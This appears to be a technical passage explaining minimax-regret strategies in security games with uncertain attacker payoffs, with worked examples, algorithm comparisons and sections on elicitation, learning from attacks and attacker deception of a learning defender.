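The method starts with a random sample of attackers, each paired with an alternative strategy, and finds the strategy with the smallest maximum regret against that sample. Because the sample leaves out most attackers, this regret is a lower bound on the true minimax regret. The method then searches all the attackers within the intervals for the one who causes this strategy the most regret. That regret is an upper bound, because the best strategy's maximum regret can't be higher. If the two bounds differ, the method adds the new attacker to the sample and solves again.

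In the two-target example, starting with a single attacker whose rewards are 5 and 5, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Attackers on the list | Best coverage of A | Lower bound | Most damaging attacker | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 5; 8 and 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 and 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 and 5; 8 and 2; 2 and 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 8 and 2, or 2 and 8 | 2 |

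In round 2, for example, the regret is 5*x* − 2.5 against the first attacker and 8 − 10*x* against the second. Both equal 1 at *x* = 0.7. But an attacker with rewards of 2 and 8 then strikes B, and the defender loses 3.5, whereas a defender who knew those rewards would have lost 1.

In every round, the computer has to find the best strategy for the list and the most damaging attacker for that strategy. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for each problem.

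### Solving for the attackers on the list

A mixed-integer program can solve the first problem exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for each combination of attacker and target. A binary search, much like the one for the maximin strategy, is faster. Each step picks a regret θ and checks whether any strategy keeps the regret within θ against every attacker on the list.

Each attacker on the list has a benchmark payoff, so a limit on regret also limits how low the defender's payoff can go. The defender can choose which target the attacker will strike. That target needs enough coverage to keep the defender's payoff from falling below the limit, and every other target needs enough coverage to be no more attractive to the attacker. Repeating this for each target the attacker might strike gives several sets of minimum coverages. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues prove that one of these sets has the lowest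 coverage at every target, so the defender needs only that set.

The table shows this calculation for θ = 2 and the two attackers who matter in the two-target example.

| Attacker's rewards | Lowest acceptable payoff | Coverages needed if the attacker strikes A | Coverages needed if the attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | −4 | A 0.6, B 0 | A 0.8, B 0.2 |
| 2 and 8 | −3 | A 0.7, B 0.925 | A 0, B 0.4 |

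With θ = 2, the first attacker requires coverage of 0.6 at A and the second requires 0.4 at B, which together use exactly one guard. With θ = 1.9, the requirements rise to 0.61 and 0.42, more than one guard can supply. The smallest achievable regret is therefore 2.

With more targets, the coverage needed against one attacker can increase the regret from another, because it may drive that attacker away from a target the defender was content to see attacked. The algorithm checks every attacker on the list against the combined coverages. If any of them causes too much regret, the algorithm takes the combined coverages as new minimums and starts again. It stops when every attacker passes or the guards run out.

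### Searching for the most damaging attacker

The second problem is harder, and Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues solve it only approximately. The strategy *x* is fixed, and the task is to find an attacker and an alternative strategy that together make the regret as large as possible. Their algorithm, ALARM, considers every combination of the target that the attacker strikes under *x* and the target that the same attacker would strike under the alternative. A game with 100 targets has 10,000 such pairs. The two-target example has four, and with *x* = 0.6 they give the following regrets.

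| Target struck at *x* = 0.6 | Target struck under the alternative | Most damaging rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8 and 2 | 2 |
| A | B | *r*A just over 1.5 times *r*B | just under 1 |
| B | A | none, since the alternative is always worse | none |
| B | B | 2 and 8 | 2 |

For each pair, ALARM runs another binary search over regret. For each value it tries, it computes how much coverage the alternative needs at the target the attacker would strike, then checks whether some attacker with payoffs within the bounds would make both choices. It can safely set the payoffs at every other target to their lowest values, because this only makes the two chosen targets more attractive by comparison.

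That still leaves products of unknown coverages and unknown payoffs at the two chosen targets. ALARM handles them by *local search*. It starts with a guess for one coverage and spreads the remaining guards over the other targets using ORIGAMI, the method for known payoffs. Finding the best attacker payoffs for fixed coverages is a linear program, and so is finding better coverages for those payoffs. The algorithm alternates between the two programs until neither improves the result, then repeats the process from a few random starting points. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues found that five starts were usually enough to reach the best solution.

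When the local search misses an attacker, ALARM may treat the regret it guessed as impossible and try a smaller one, so it can underestimate the maximum regret but not overestimate it. The upper bound may then be too low, and the method may stop too early. If the search in round 2 of the example had missed the attacker with rewards of 2 and 8 and found only regrets of 1, the two bounds would have met. The method would then have reported a maximum regret of 1 at *x* = 0.7 instead of the true 2.5.

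### Speed and accuracy in tests

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues tested the algorithms on random games with eight guards. Rewards ranged from 1 to 14, penalties from −14 to −1, and every payoff interval was 2 wide. Each result is an average over 120 games, 20 for each of six settings that control how closely the attacker's rewards match the defender's.

| Task | Compared with | Speed | Loss of quality |
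|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy for a finite list | Mixed-integer program | About 68 times faster with 60 targets | Within 0.01% |
| Most damaging attacker | One large nonlinear program with yes-or-no variables | About 100 times faster with 100 targets | At most 1% on average |
| Most damaging attacker | A separate nonlinear program for each pair of targets | About 30 times faster with 100 targets | At most 1% on average |

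With 50 targets, the complete method took 15 rounds and about ten minutes. With 20 targets, it came within 5% of the final answer after nine rounds, so a defender short of time can stop early. Adding 3,000 sampled constraints in each round made the method about six times faster than adding 100. The algorithm for the maximin strategy is far faster, even with 10,000 targets.

The paper also says that the running time grows about fourteenfold with every five extra targets. This can't be true across the sizes tested. The six steps from 10 to 40 targets would multiply the time by about 7.5 million, yet no plotted time exceeds 2,500 seconds.

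The mixed-integer program in the first row gives an exact answer, so the 0.01% measures the actual error. The nonlinear programs in the other rows ran on Knitro, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer only for convex problems. Agreement within 1% there shows that ALARM does about as well as a slower search that can itself miss the worst attacker. The tests also used narrow intervals, and wider ones make it easier to miss an unusual attacker.

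### The three-target example, reworked

In the paper, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues argue against maximin using a game with one guard and three targets. The same game shows how much such an attacker can matter.

| Target | Defender's payoff with a guard | Defender's payoff without | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 0 to 10 | −4 to 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 to 10 | −4 to 0 |
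| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 to 10 | −4 to 0 |

The published minimax-regret coverages are 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, with a maximum regret of 6.2.

Now consider an attacker with rewards of 2.2, 0.01 and 0.001 and penalties of −4, 0 and 0, all within the intervals. Against the published strategy, target 1 is worth

0.66 × 2.2 − 0.34 × 4 = 1.452 − 1.36 = 0.092

to this attacker. Target 2 is worth 0.56 × 0.01 = 0.0056, and target 3 is worth less than 0.001. The attacker strikes target 1, and the defender gets −7 + 0.34 = −6.66.

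Suppose the defender had used coverages of 0.36, 0.64 and 0 instead. Target 1 would then be worth

0.64 × 2.2 − 0.36 × 4 = 1.408 − 1.44 = −0.032.

Target 2 would be worth 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0036 to the attacker and target 3 would be worth 0.001, so the attacker would strike target 2. The defender would get −6 + 11 × 0.64 = 1.04. The regret is 1.04 + 6.66 = 7.70, above the published maximum of 6.2.

The game is small enough to solve by hand. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the coverages of the three targets. We consider in turn each target the attacker might strike.

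If the attacker strikes target 1, the defender gets −7 + *x*₁. An informed defender would rather see the attack fall on target 2, with as much coverage there as possible. But extra coverage makes target 2 less attractive, so target 1 must become less attractive too. Its coverage has to rise above *x*₁, which leaves slightly less than 1 − *x*₁ for target 2 and a payoff slightly below −6 + 11(1 − *x*₁). The regret can therefore get as close as we like to

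−6 + 11(1 − *x*₁) + 7 − *x*₁ = 12(1 − *x*₁).

The attackers who come closest to this limit find target 1 only just worth striking, so a sliver of extra coverage puts them off.

If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender gets −6 + 11*x*₂. Regret from this attack is largest when the attacker prefers target 2 so strongly that he would strike it even if it were always guarded. A defender who knew this would always guard target 2 and get 5, so the regret is 5 − (−6 + 11*x*₂) = 11(1 − *x*₂).

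If the attacker strikes target 3, the maximum regret depends on two kinds of attacker. An attacker who wants only target 3 causes a regret of 8(1 − *x*₃). An attacker who finds target 3 only just worth striking causes a regret that approaches 10 − 19*x*₃, which is larger when *x*₃ is below 0.18.

| Coverages | Largest regret if target 1 is struck | If target 2 is struck | If target 3 is struck |
|---|---|---|---|
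| Published: 0.34, 0.44, 0.22 | 7.92 | 6.16 | 6.24 |
| Recalculated: 0.439, 0.388, 0.172 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

The second row comes from setting 12(1 − *x*₁), 11(1 − *x*₂) and 10 − 19*x*₃ equal to the same θ and requiring the coverages to add up to 1:

(1 − θ/12) + (1 − θ/11) + (10 − θ)/19 = 1.

This gives θ ≈ 6.73, with coverages of about 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. The published strategy puts too little coverage on target 1, and its true maximum regret is 7.92.

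Even after the correction, maximin's maximum regret is 11, which is 4.27 above the smallest achievable. Its worst payoff is −6, compared with −6.56 for the strategy with the smallest maximum regret.

### Checking a reported regret

Poker researchers have a similar problem. They judge a poker program by how much it would lose to the strongest possible opponent, which nobody can calculate exactly in a large game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) measures how much a program loses to an opponent that uses a simple rule to pick its best action at each turn. This opponent can't win more on average than the strongest one would, so its winnings are a lower bound. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trains stronger opponents, which can raise the lower bound but don't provide an upper bound. Its results approached the exact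 answer in small games, and in large ones the trained opponents learned to beat a version of AlphaZero, the program best known for chess and Go.

Any attacker that a search finds is possible, so the maximum regret is at least the regret against that attacker. But a local search can miss a worse attacker, so if it finds no regret above 6.2, the defender has an estimate of the maximum but no guarantee that it is right. This is a serious weakness for a defender who chose minimax regret in order to promise an inquiry a limit on regret.

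Disproving a reported figure can take little work, as the example of the attacker with a reward of 2.2 shows. The benchmark for any single attacker is easy to compute exactly because that attacker's payoffs are known. So anyone with the coverages and the payoff intervals can generate thousands of attackers and calculate the regret each one causes.

Which attackers are tested matters more than how many. In the three-target game, 64 attackers have all their payoffs at the ends of their intervals, and the largest regret that any of them causes the published strategy is 6.24. Testing only these would have confirmed the published figure but missed the most damaging attackers, whose reward at target 1 is just over 2, in an interval from 0 to 10. A good test therefore includes attackers who only just prefer the target they strike, because a small change in coverage would have sent them elsewhere.

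These attackers also depend on the defender's strategy. If the defender uses the recalculated coverages, the attacker with a reward of 2.2 at target 1 strikes target 2 and causes a regret of only about 2.8. The defender therefore has to search again after every change of strategy, even a small one.

A defender can also check whether a better strategy might exist. The method is to give some attackers weights that add up to 1 and find the smallest average regret that any strategy can achieve against them. No strategy's maximum regret is below its average, so this is a lower bound on the minimax regret. In the two-target example, let the attacker with rewards of 8 and 2 have a weight of one third and the attacker with rewards of 2 and 8 a weight of two thirds. For any *x* between 0.2 and 0.8, the average regret is

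(8 − 10*x*)/3 + 2(5*x* − 1)/3 = 2,

and outside that range it is higher. No strategy can therefore have a maximum regret below 2.

A true upper bound is harder to find because it has to cover every possible attacker. In a small game, the defender can check the cases by hand, as above. In a larger one, a global solver can divide the possible attackers into groups and bound the regret in each, but the running time may grow very quickly with the number of targets.

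### Exact methods for special cases

The defender does not need to search for the worst attacker if they list the possible attackers. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023) does this for a defender who places sensors to stop an attacker with one of several possible goals. The benchmark for each type of attacker is a fixed number that the defender can calculate in advance. The defender then solves a single optimisation problem in which the maximum regret must be at least as large as the regret against each type. The guarantee covers only the types on the list.

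Zero-sum games are much easier than the general case. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues found an exact method for them that also allows the defender's payoffs to be uncertain. Because the attacker always strikes where the defender loses most, a single linear program finds the best strategy for a finite list of attackers. The attacker who causes the most regret is also easy to find. If the attacker strikes a given target under the current strategy, regret is largest when the reward there is at the top of its interval and the payoffs at all other targets are at the bottom of theirs. A formula then gives the penalty at the struck target.

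Suppose the defender in the two-target example loses exactly what the attacker gains. If the attacker strikes A, regret is greatest when the rewards are 8 at A and 2 at B. The defender then loses 8(1 − *x*), whereas a defender who knew the rewards would lose 1.6. If the attacker strikes B, regret is greatest when the rewards are 2 at A and 8 at B, and the corresponding losses are 8*x* and 1.6. The minimax-regret strategy is *x* = 0.5, where both regrets equal 2.4.

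The time to find the most damaging attacker grows with the cube of the number of targets. In tests, the complete method solved games with 800 targets in 53 seconds on average, while a general nonlinear solver needed about 20 minutes for games with 200. But the method works only if the game is zero-sum.

Another approach treats the choice of strategy as a game between the defender and nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the uncertain payoffs to make the regret as large as possible. The *double oracle* method starts with a few options for each side and finds the equilibrium of this small game. It then adds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy and repeats until neither side can gain from a new option. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) applies the method to planning problems in which finding each best response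 requires solving only one standard optimisation problem. Each round also gives a valid lower bound on the minimax regret, for the same reason as the weights in the two-target example. The method works well as long as the best responses are exact.

### Regret for patrol policies learned by trial and error

Rangers plan patrols every month, and poachers react to earlier patrols. Xu and colleagues studied seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park and found that more patrolling in a cell made later poaching less likely there and more likely in neighbouring cells. A patrol plan therefore becomes a *policy*, a rule for allocating patrol effort each month given last month's patrols and the number of animals. There are far too many policies for the methods above to handle.

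Xu and colleagues' method, MIRROR, is a double oracle in which both best responses come from reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. One learner trains a patrol policy against nature's current mix of poachers. The other looks for the poachers that give the current patrols the highest regret. This second learner must also train a rival patrol policy, because regret depends on how well the rangers could have done against those poachers. Training a new rival after every small change to the poachers would take too long, so the learner alternates between improving the rival, changing the poachers and doing both at once.

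The researchers prove that the method comes within a chosen margin of the minimax regret after a finite number of rounds, but the proof assumes that both learners find true best responses. They report that in practice the learners don't always do so, and a policy trained for one kind of poacher sometimes did worse against that poacher than a policy trained for another. To compensate, they train policies against slightly altered poachers and add these policies to the defender's options. They stop after ten rounds to save time. The proof also needs the defender's payoff to change smoothly with the patrols. It does here, because the model gives each cell a probability of attack, but it would not if an attacker always struck the single best target.

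In simulations of 25 to 100 cells, each a square kilometre, MIRROR had a lower maximum regret than every alternative in every setting, including a policy trained for the midpoints of the intervals and one trained for the worst case. The researchers consider 5 to 15 hours of computing acceptable for a plan that rangers make once a month. But they measured regret only against the poachers that the method had generated, and used the best policy it had found against each one as the benchmark. Both choices can make the regret look smaller than it is, so the figures are not guarantees. The comparison is still informative because every method faced the same poachers and benchmarks.

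Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Restless and Uncertain*, extended the idea to problems in which a planner with a limited budget chooses each round which of many separate cases to act on, such as which patients a health worker should visit. MIRROR itself failed to learn good policies with as few as five cases of two states each, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Their version learns a separate policy for each case and a penalty for using the budget, and uses separate networks for the poorly informed planner's opponent and the rival policy. In tests based on a maternal health programme in India, its maximum regret was about half that of the best alternative. They too measured regret against the best strategy found in the experiment, and their proof of convergence assumes true best responses.

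Some reinforcement learning methods train the learner on the tasks where its regret is highest. Since the best possible score on each task is unknown, they use a substitute for regret, such as the highest score so far minus the score the learner expects. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common substitutes on 2,500 simulated navigation tasks for a robot. The substitutes tracked how often the robot already succeeded instead of its regret, so the robot spent much of its training on tasks it had mastered. Choosing tasks by regret worked well in simple settings where the researchers could calculate the true regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimating regret as a fundamental challenge for these methods.

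*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) avoids the benchmark by dropping regret as its objective. Its method forecasts where poachers will set snares and prepares for the worst probability distribution within a set distance of the forecast. The defender then compares only payoffs and does not need to train a rival policy.

A ranger service that prefers to minimise its maximum regret can still audit a learned policy before using it. It can hold the policy fixed, run several new searches for the poachers who cause the most regret, and train a rival policy against each of them for much longer than the original method did. If this audit finds noticeably higher regret, the original estimate was too low. Otherwise, the service can report the estimate as the largest regret found so far.

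## Narrowing the bounds with expert answers and observed attacks

The minimax-regret strategy in the two-target example has a maximum regret of 2. A defender who finds that too high can reduce it only by learning more about the attacker, whether by asking the expert more questions, sending out sensors or watching where attackers strike.

### One question at a time

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues developed the first procedure for this in security games. The defender asks an expert whether a payoff is above the midpoint of its interval, and either answer cuts the interval in half. The defender then recomputes the minimax-regret strategy and asks again, stopping when the regret is low enough or the budget for experts runs out. (The loop printed in the paper joins the two conditions with "or" where it needs "and", and would keep asking after the money had gone.)

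The first question in the two-target example could be whether the reward at A is above 5, or whether the reward at B is.

| Question | Answer | Reward at A | Reward at B | New coverage of A | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reward at A above 5? | Yes | 5 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 0.66 | 1.38 |
| Is the reward at A above 5? | No | 2 to 5 | 2 to 8 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| Is the reward at B above 5? | Yes | 2 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
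| Is the reward at B above 5? | No | 2 to 8 | 2 to 5 | 0.63 | 1.71 |

The question about A is better because its worst answer leaves the same regret as the worst answer about B, and its best answer leaves much less.

A "yes" about A rules out the attacker with rewards of 2 and 8, against whom an informed defender would lose only 1. Among attackers who strike B, the one who causes the most regret now has rewards of 5 and 8, and an informed defender would lose 1.92 to that attacker. The regret from an attack on B therefore falls from 5*x* − 1 to 5*x* − 1.92, which equals the regret from an attack on A, 8 − 10*x*, when both are 1.38. A "no" helps less, because it rules out the attacker with rewards of 8 and 2 but not attackers who only just prefer A and would have switched to B if A had slightly more coverage. They cause a regret of almost 10 − 15*x*, which equals 5*x* − 1 at *x* = 0.55, where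 both are 1.75.

The second question should be about B, whatever the expert says about A. If the first answer was "yes", the second brings the maximum regret down to 1.06 or 1.00. If it was "no", the second leaves it at 1.50 or 1.43.

### Why the widest interval can be the wrong one to ask about

The defender can sometimes reduce the maximum regret more by asking about a payoff with a narrower interval. Suppose the interval at B were 2 to 9, wider than the one at A. The maximum regret would start at 2.06. Asking about A would reduce it to 1.48 or 1.82, depending on the answer, and asking about B would reduce it to 1.82 or 1.78, so asking about A would still be better.

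A wide interval can also be irrelevant. Suppose A and B are each worth between 10 and 12 to the attacker, and a third target C is worth between 0 and 4. The single guard must leave either A or B unprotected at least half the time, so the attacker can expect at least 5 from one of them and will never strike C. No answer about C can change the regret, even though its interval is twice as wide as the others.

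The best question also depends on the defender's criterion. A maximin defender in the two-target example gains nothing by asking about A, because the coverage stays at 2/3 and the guaranteed loss at 3.33 after either answer. A "yes" about B does help. The attacker can then value A at most 1.6 times as much as B, so a coverage of 0.615 keeps every attacker away from A and limits the loss to 3.08. An agency should therefore choose its criterion before it pays for the expert's time.

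### Rules for choosing the question

With many targets, the defender needs a rule for choosing the next question. In the tests by Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, each question covers both the reward and the penalty at one target, because an expert who studies a target usually learns about both, so each question has four possible answers.

Their *myopic* rule calculates the minimax regret after each possible answer, averages the four results and asks about the target with the lowest average. In the two-target example, where the penalty is known and there are only two answers, the averages are 1.57 for A and 1.73 for B, so the rule asks about A first. Averaging treats all the answers as equally likely, which introduces a uniform prior that the intervals were meant to avoid. The prior affects only which question comes first, and the regret guarantee after the answer does not depend on it.

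For each target, the *optimistic* rule considers only an answer that would rule out the attacker who currently causes the most regret. The *pessimistic* rule assumes that the answer will leave that attacker possible. In the two-target example, two attackers tie for causing the most regret. Whichever one the solver returns, each rule either chooses A or rates the two questions equally.

The myopic rule is slow because it solves four minimax-regret problems per target before every question, or 20 problems for five targets and 80 for twenty. For the other two rules, the researchers saved time by estimating the regret from a finite list of attackers.

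In games with five targets, the myopic rule reduced the regret fastest, followed by the optimistic rule, the pessimistic rule and questions about random targets. The differences were small, and the myopic rule took about 20 times as long to run as the others. With 20 targets the myopic rule was too slow to run, and the optimistic rule reduced the regret significantly faster than the pessimistic rule or random questions. It took only 8% longer to run than random questions. The optimistic rule is probably the best default for a defender with more than a handful of targets.

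The procedure assumes that the expert is always right. Suppose the expert says that the reward at A is not above 5 when the true rewards are 8 and 2. The defender moves to a coverage of 0.55 and loses 4.5, whereas an informed defender would lose 2. The regret of 2.5 exceeds both the guaranteed 1.75 and the 2 that the defender started with. A wrong answer causes less regret when the true payoff is close to the midpoint, which is presumably where experts are most likely to be wrong. If the true reward at A were 5.5, the same answer would cause a regret of 1.83.

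### Sensors that inspect several targets at once

In a wildlife park, a drone that counts animals can replace some of the questions to experts. It flies over several cells in one trip, so the defender must choose a path instead of a single target. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues extended the procedure to this case, assuming that drones are scarce and might fly only about every six months.

Working out the regret after every possible result of every possible flight would take too long. Their method looks only at the current solution, which consists of the minimax-regret patrol, the payoffs that cause it the most regret, and the patrol that would have been best against those payoffs. For each cell, the method compares what the two patrols would lose there. These gaps add up to the maximum regret, so the cells with the largest gaps account for most of it and are the ones to inspect. (The paper's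 formula subtracts in the opposite order, which, taken literally, would steer the drone away from them.)

A simple way to plan the flight is to start at the cell with the largest gap and keep moving to the best neighbouring cell. This can miss a better path that starts at a cell with a smaller gap. The researchers instead treat the map as a network in which each cell visited adds its gap to the path's total, and use a standard network-flow algorithm to find the path with the largest total.

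In a simulated park of 25 cells, each two kilometres square, with five flights of three cells each, both methods reduced the regret significantly more than random flights and took no longer to compute. But the simulation assumed that every flight halves the intervals for the cells it covers, and a real count may narrow them much less.

### Learning from where attackers strike

Observed attacks also narrow the bounds. If the defender uses a coverage of 0.6 at A and the attacker strikes A, the attacker must value A at least 1.5 times as much as B. The largest possible regret then falls from 2 to 0.8 if the defender raises the coverage at A to 0.72. If the attacker strikes B instead, the largest possible regret falls to 1.75. An observed attack can be more useful than an expert's answer because it bounds the ratio of the attacker's rewards, and the best defence depends only on that ratio.

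A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can choose coverages to learn as much as possible. If the attacker is indifferent at some coverage between 0.2 and 0.8, testing 0.5 shows which half of that range contains the indifference point. Each further test at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, so after ten attacks the defender knows the point to within 0.0006.

Letchford and colleagues were the first to generalise this to any number of actions. Each target has a region of defender strategies that lead the attacker to strike it, and the boundary between neighbouring regions is flat. Their algorithm tries random strategies until it has found one in every region, then searches along lines between them to locate the boundaries. Given the boundaries, it can find the best strategy by linear programming, as if the payoffs were known.

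Random strategies may take a very long time to hit a small region. The number of attacks the method needs also grows with the number of ways to post the guards, which is usually enormous. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, solved both problems by working with coverages. Their algorithm leaves targets that haven't been attacked yet unprotected and looks for the best strategy that protects only the others. If the attacker then strikes one of the unprotected targets, the algorithm has found a new region, and otherwise those targets don't need protection.

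For *n* targets and payoffs described by *L* bits, this method needs a number of attacks roughly proportional to *n*^6.5 × *L*. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced this to about *n*³ × *L*. It also proved that in general Stackelberg games the attacks needed can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, because a valuable region may lie in any of exponentially many corners. In a security game, the defender knows which corner to check. The defender covers a known target as heavily as possible while the attacker still prefers it to the other known targets, and leaves every undiscovered target uncovered. If the attacker still strikes the known target, the attacker will not switch to an undiscovered target under any coverage that keeps the known target preferable to the other known ones.

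Even the better figure is far more attacks than most defenders will ever observe. For the 2,423 cells of the Ugandan park, *n*³ is about 14 billion, and rangers there recorded 2,352 attacks in a year. These are worst-case limits, and an actual search might need far fewer attacks. The methods also rely on technical conditions. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that earlier guarantees let the leader decide what an indifferent follower does, or ignore how precisely a strategy has to be written down.

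Blum and colleagues consider learning questionable against terrorists but reasonable against smugglers, whose attempts are routine. They also point out that learning avoids the loss in defender payoff that comes with a robust strategy, because the defender ends up preparing for the real attacker.

Learning the attacker's type can lose the defender more than it saves, even when it takes only one attack. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, a later chapter by the same researchers, gives an example with one guard and two targets, where the defender loses a large amount *L* at the first and 1 at the second. The attacker is equally likely to value the first target twice as much as the second or to value both the same. Covering the first target 3/5 of the time would reveal the attacker's type after one attack, but it risks an expected loss of 0.4*L*. Covering it 2/3 of the time is safe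 against both types. Knowing that the attacker values both targets equally would save only 1/6 per attack, so the experiment is worthwhile only if the defender expects more than about 2.4*L* attacks, or 2,400 if *L* is 1,000.

### Two meanings of regret

Research on learning also uses the word "regret", with a different meaning. The maximum regret over payoff intervals is the largest value of *V*(*u*) − *v*(*x*, *u*) over all attackers *u* in *U*, with a separate benchmark for each attacker. Regret over a sequence of *T* rounds is

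*R*_T = max over *x* of [sum over *t* of *v*(*x*, *u*_t)] − sum over *t* of *v*(*x*_t, *u*_t),

where *u*_t is the attacker in round *t* and *x*_t the strategy the defender used. If the defender's algorithm makes random choices, the last sum is an average over them. The benchmark is now the best *single* strategy for the whole sequence, chosen with hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. It may still have a lot of regret in the first sense.

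Suppose attackers with rewards of 8 and 2 alternate with attackers with rewards of 2 and 8. The best fixed coverage of A is 0.8.

| Coverage of A | Average loss | Regret over time, per round | Maximum regret over the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The minimax-regret strategy accumulates regret over time in every pair of rounds, while the strategy with no regret over time has a regret of 3 against every second attacker. "No regret" in a paper about learning therefore does not limit what an inquiry could find after a single attack.

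Regret over time is an appealing measure because the defender can keep it low without assuming anything about the order in which attackers arrive. The chapter describes a method by Balcan and colleagues for a defender who knows the payoffs of every possible attacker type but not which type will come next. The algorithm gives every candidate strategy a weight and lowers the weights of those that would have done badly against past attackers. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, the total regret over *T* rounds grows with √*T*, so halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, the total grows with *T*^(2/3), and halving the regret per round takes eight times as many rounds.

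### When learning fails

A defender who starts with only payoff intervals is unlikely to know every attacker type's exact payoffs. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, call this assumption unreasonable in practice and drop it. In their model, a follower of random type arrives in each round, and the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common they are. If the leader sees only the follower's action, any algorithm accumulates regret of about 2^(2*L*) in some small games, where *L* is the number of bits per payoff. With 32 bits, that is 2^64. This happens because the leader's only good strategies lie in one tiny region, and the leader sees the same response until it plays a strategy in that region.

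If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, regret of order √*T* becomes possible again. For a security agency, identifying who carried out an attack can therefore matter as much as recording where it happened. The proof uses general payoff tables, so security games may be easier.

Conditions that change from day to day can make learning impossible even when the defender knows the payoffs. The value of attacking a flight may depend on who is on board, and poaching depends on the weather. In *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024) let both players see such a *context* before each round. They proved that if an adversary picks both the contexts and the attackers, every algorithm can suffer regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, so the defender's average regret per round need not shrink to zero.

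The proof relies on a guessing game. Suppose attackers want A on days when traffic is above some secret level and B on other days. A defender who knew the level would always be prepared. But the adversary can always choose a day whose traffic falls between the highest level known to mean B and the lowest known to mean A, so the defender can't use past experience to predict the target. The adversary can repeat this forever because there is always another value in between.

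Learning becomes possible again if either the contexts or the attackers arrive at random, with regret of roughly √*T*. An attacker can't control the weather but may be able to wait for a suitable day, and so choose the conditions that accompany an attack. This is close to the impossible case, in which an adversary chooses both the contexts and the attackers.

The number of attacks can change too. Poachers may set more snares in some seasons, and an intruder in a computer network can strike more servers after taking over more machines. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, allow the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes to vary arbitrarily from round to round. Their algorithms keep regret to order √*T*, even when the defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks,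 and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The algorithms express the payoff of every candidate strategy in terms of the payoffs of a few basic strategies, so a single observed total gives information about all of them. But the method assumes that the defender knows the payoffs of every type of attacker, so it cannot replace elicitation.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

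A defender who learns from observed attacks assumes that attackers strike the targets they really want. Letchford and colleagues justify this by supposing that a new attacker arrives each round, or that the attacker thinks only about the current round. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that standard methods work if the follower always gives a best response and doesn't know that the leader is learning. An attacker who expects to return may strike a less attractive target now in order to face a weaker defence later. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who do this by imitating another type of follower.

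In the two-target example, suppose the attacker's rewards are 2 at A and 8 at B. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to cover A only 0.2 of the time. The attacker then gains 1.6 on average from each attack on B, and the defender loses 1. But the attacker could behave as if the rewards were 8 at A and 4 at B. The defender would then cover A 2/3 of the time, which would make an attacker with those rewards indifferent between the targets. The real attacker could therefore keep attacking B without revealing the deception, and would gain 5.33 on average from each attack while the defender lost 3.33.

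This is the maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without observing any attacks. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, prove that leading the defender to a maximin strategy is always one of the attacker's best deceptions in a security game. Our attacker gains nothing by going further and pretending to value A more than twice as much as B. The defender would then raise the coverage of A above 2/3, expecting an attack there, and an attack on B would expose the pretence.

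The result assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception indefinitely. An attacker who is willing to be found out could imitate rewards of 8 and 2 until the defender raises the coverage of A to 0.8, and then strike B once for an expected 6.4. The defender would lose 4, which is worse than under maximin. Gan and colleagues also leave out the attacker's losses from deception while the defender is still learning, and these losses may deter small operators. If many poachers hunt independently in the same park, each one who sets snares in a poor spot to mislead the rangers bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with the others.

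*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the follower in a general Stackelberg game can always compute optimal or near-optimal fake payoffs. The defender therefore can't rely on deception being too hard for an attacker to compute.

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that assigns a strategy to each set of payoffs the attacker appears to have. In their example, the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either of two targets, and the attacker's true rewards are 3 and 1. An honest attacker gets 0.75, but one who pretends that the rewards are equal gets 1.5, because the defender then splits the guard evenly. Suppose the defender instead responds to equal rewards by covering the second target slightly less, at 0.49. An attacker with equal rewards would strictly prefer that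 target, so the real attacker has to strike it to maintain the pretence and gets only about 0.5, less than by being honest.

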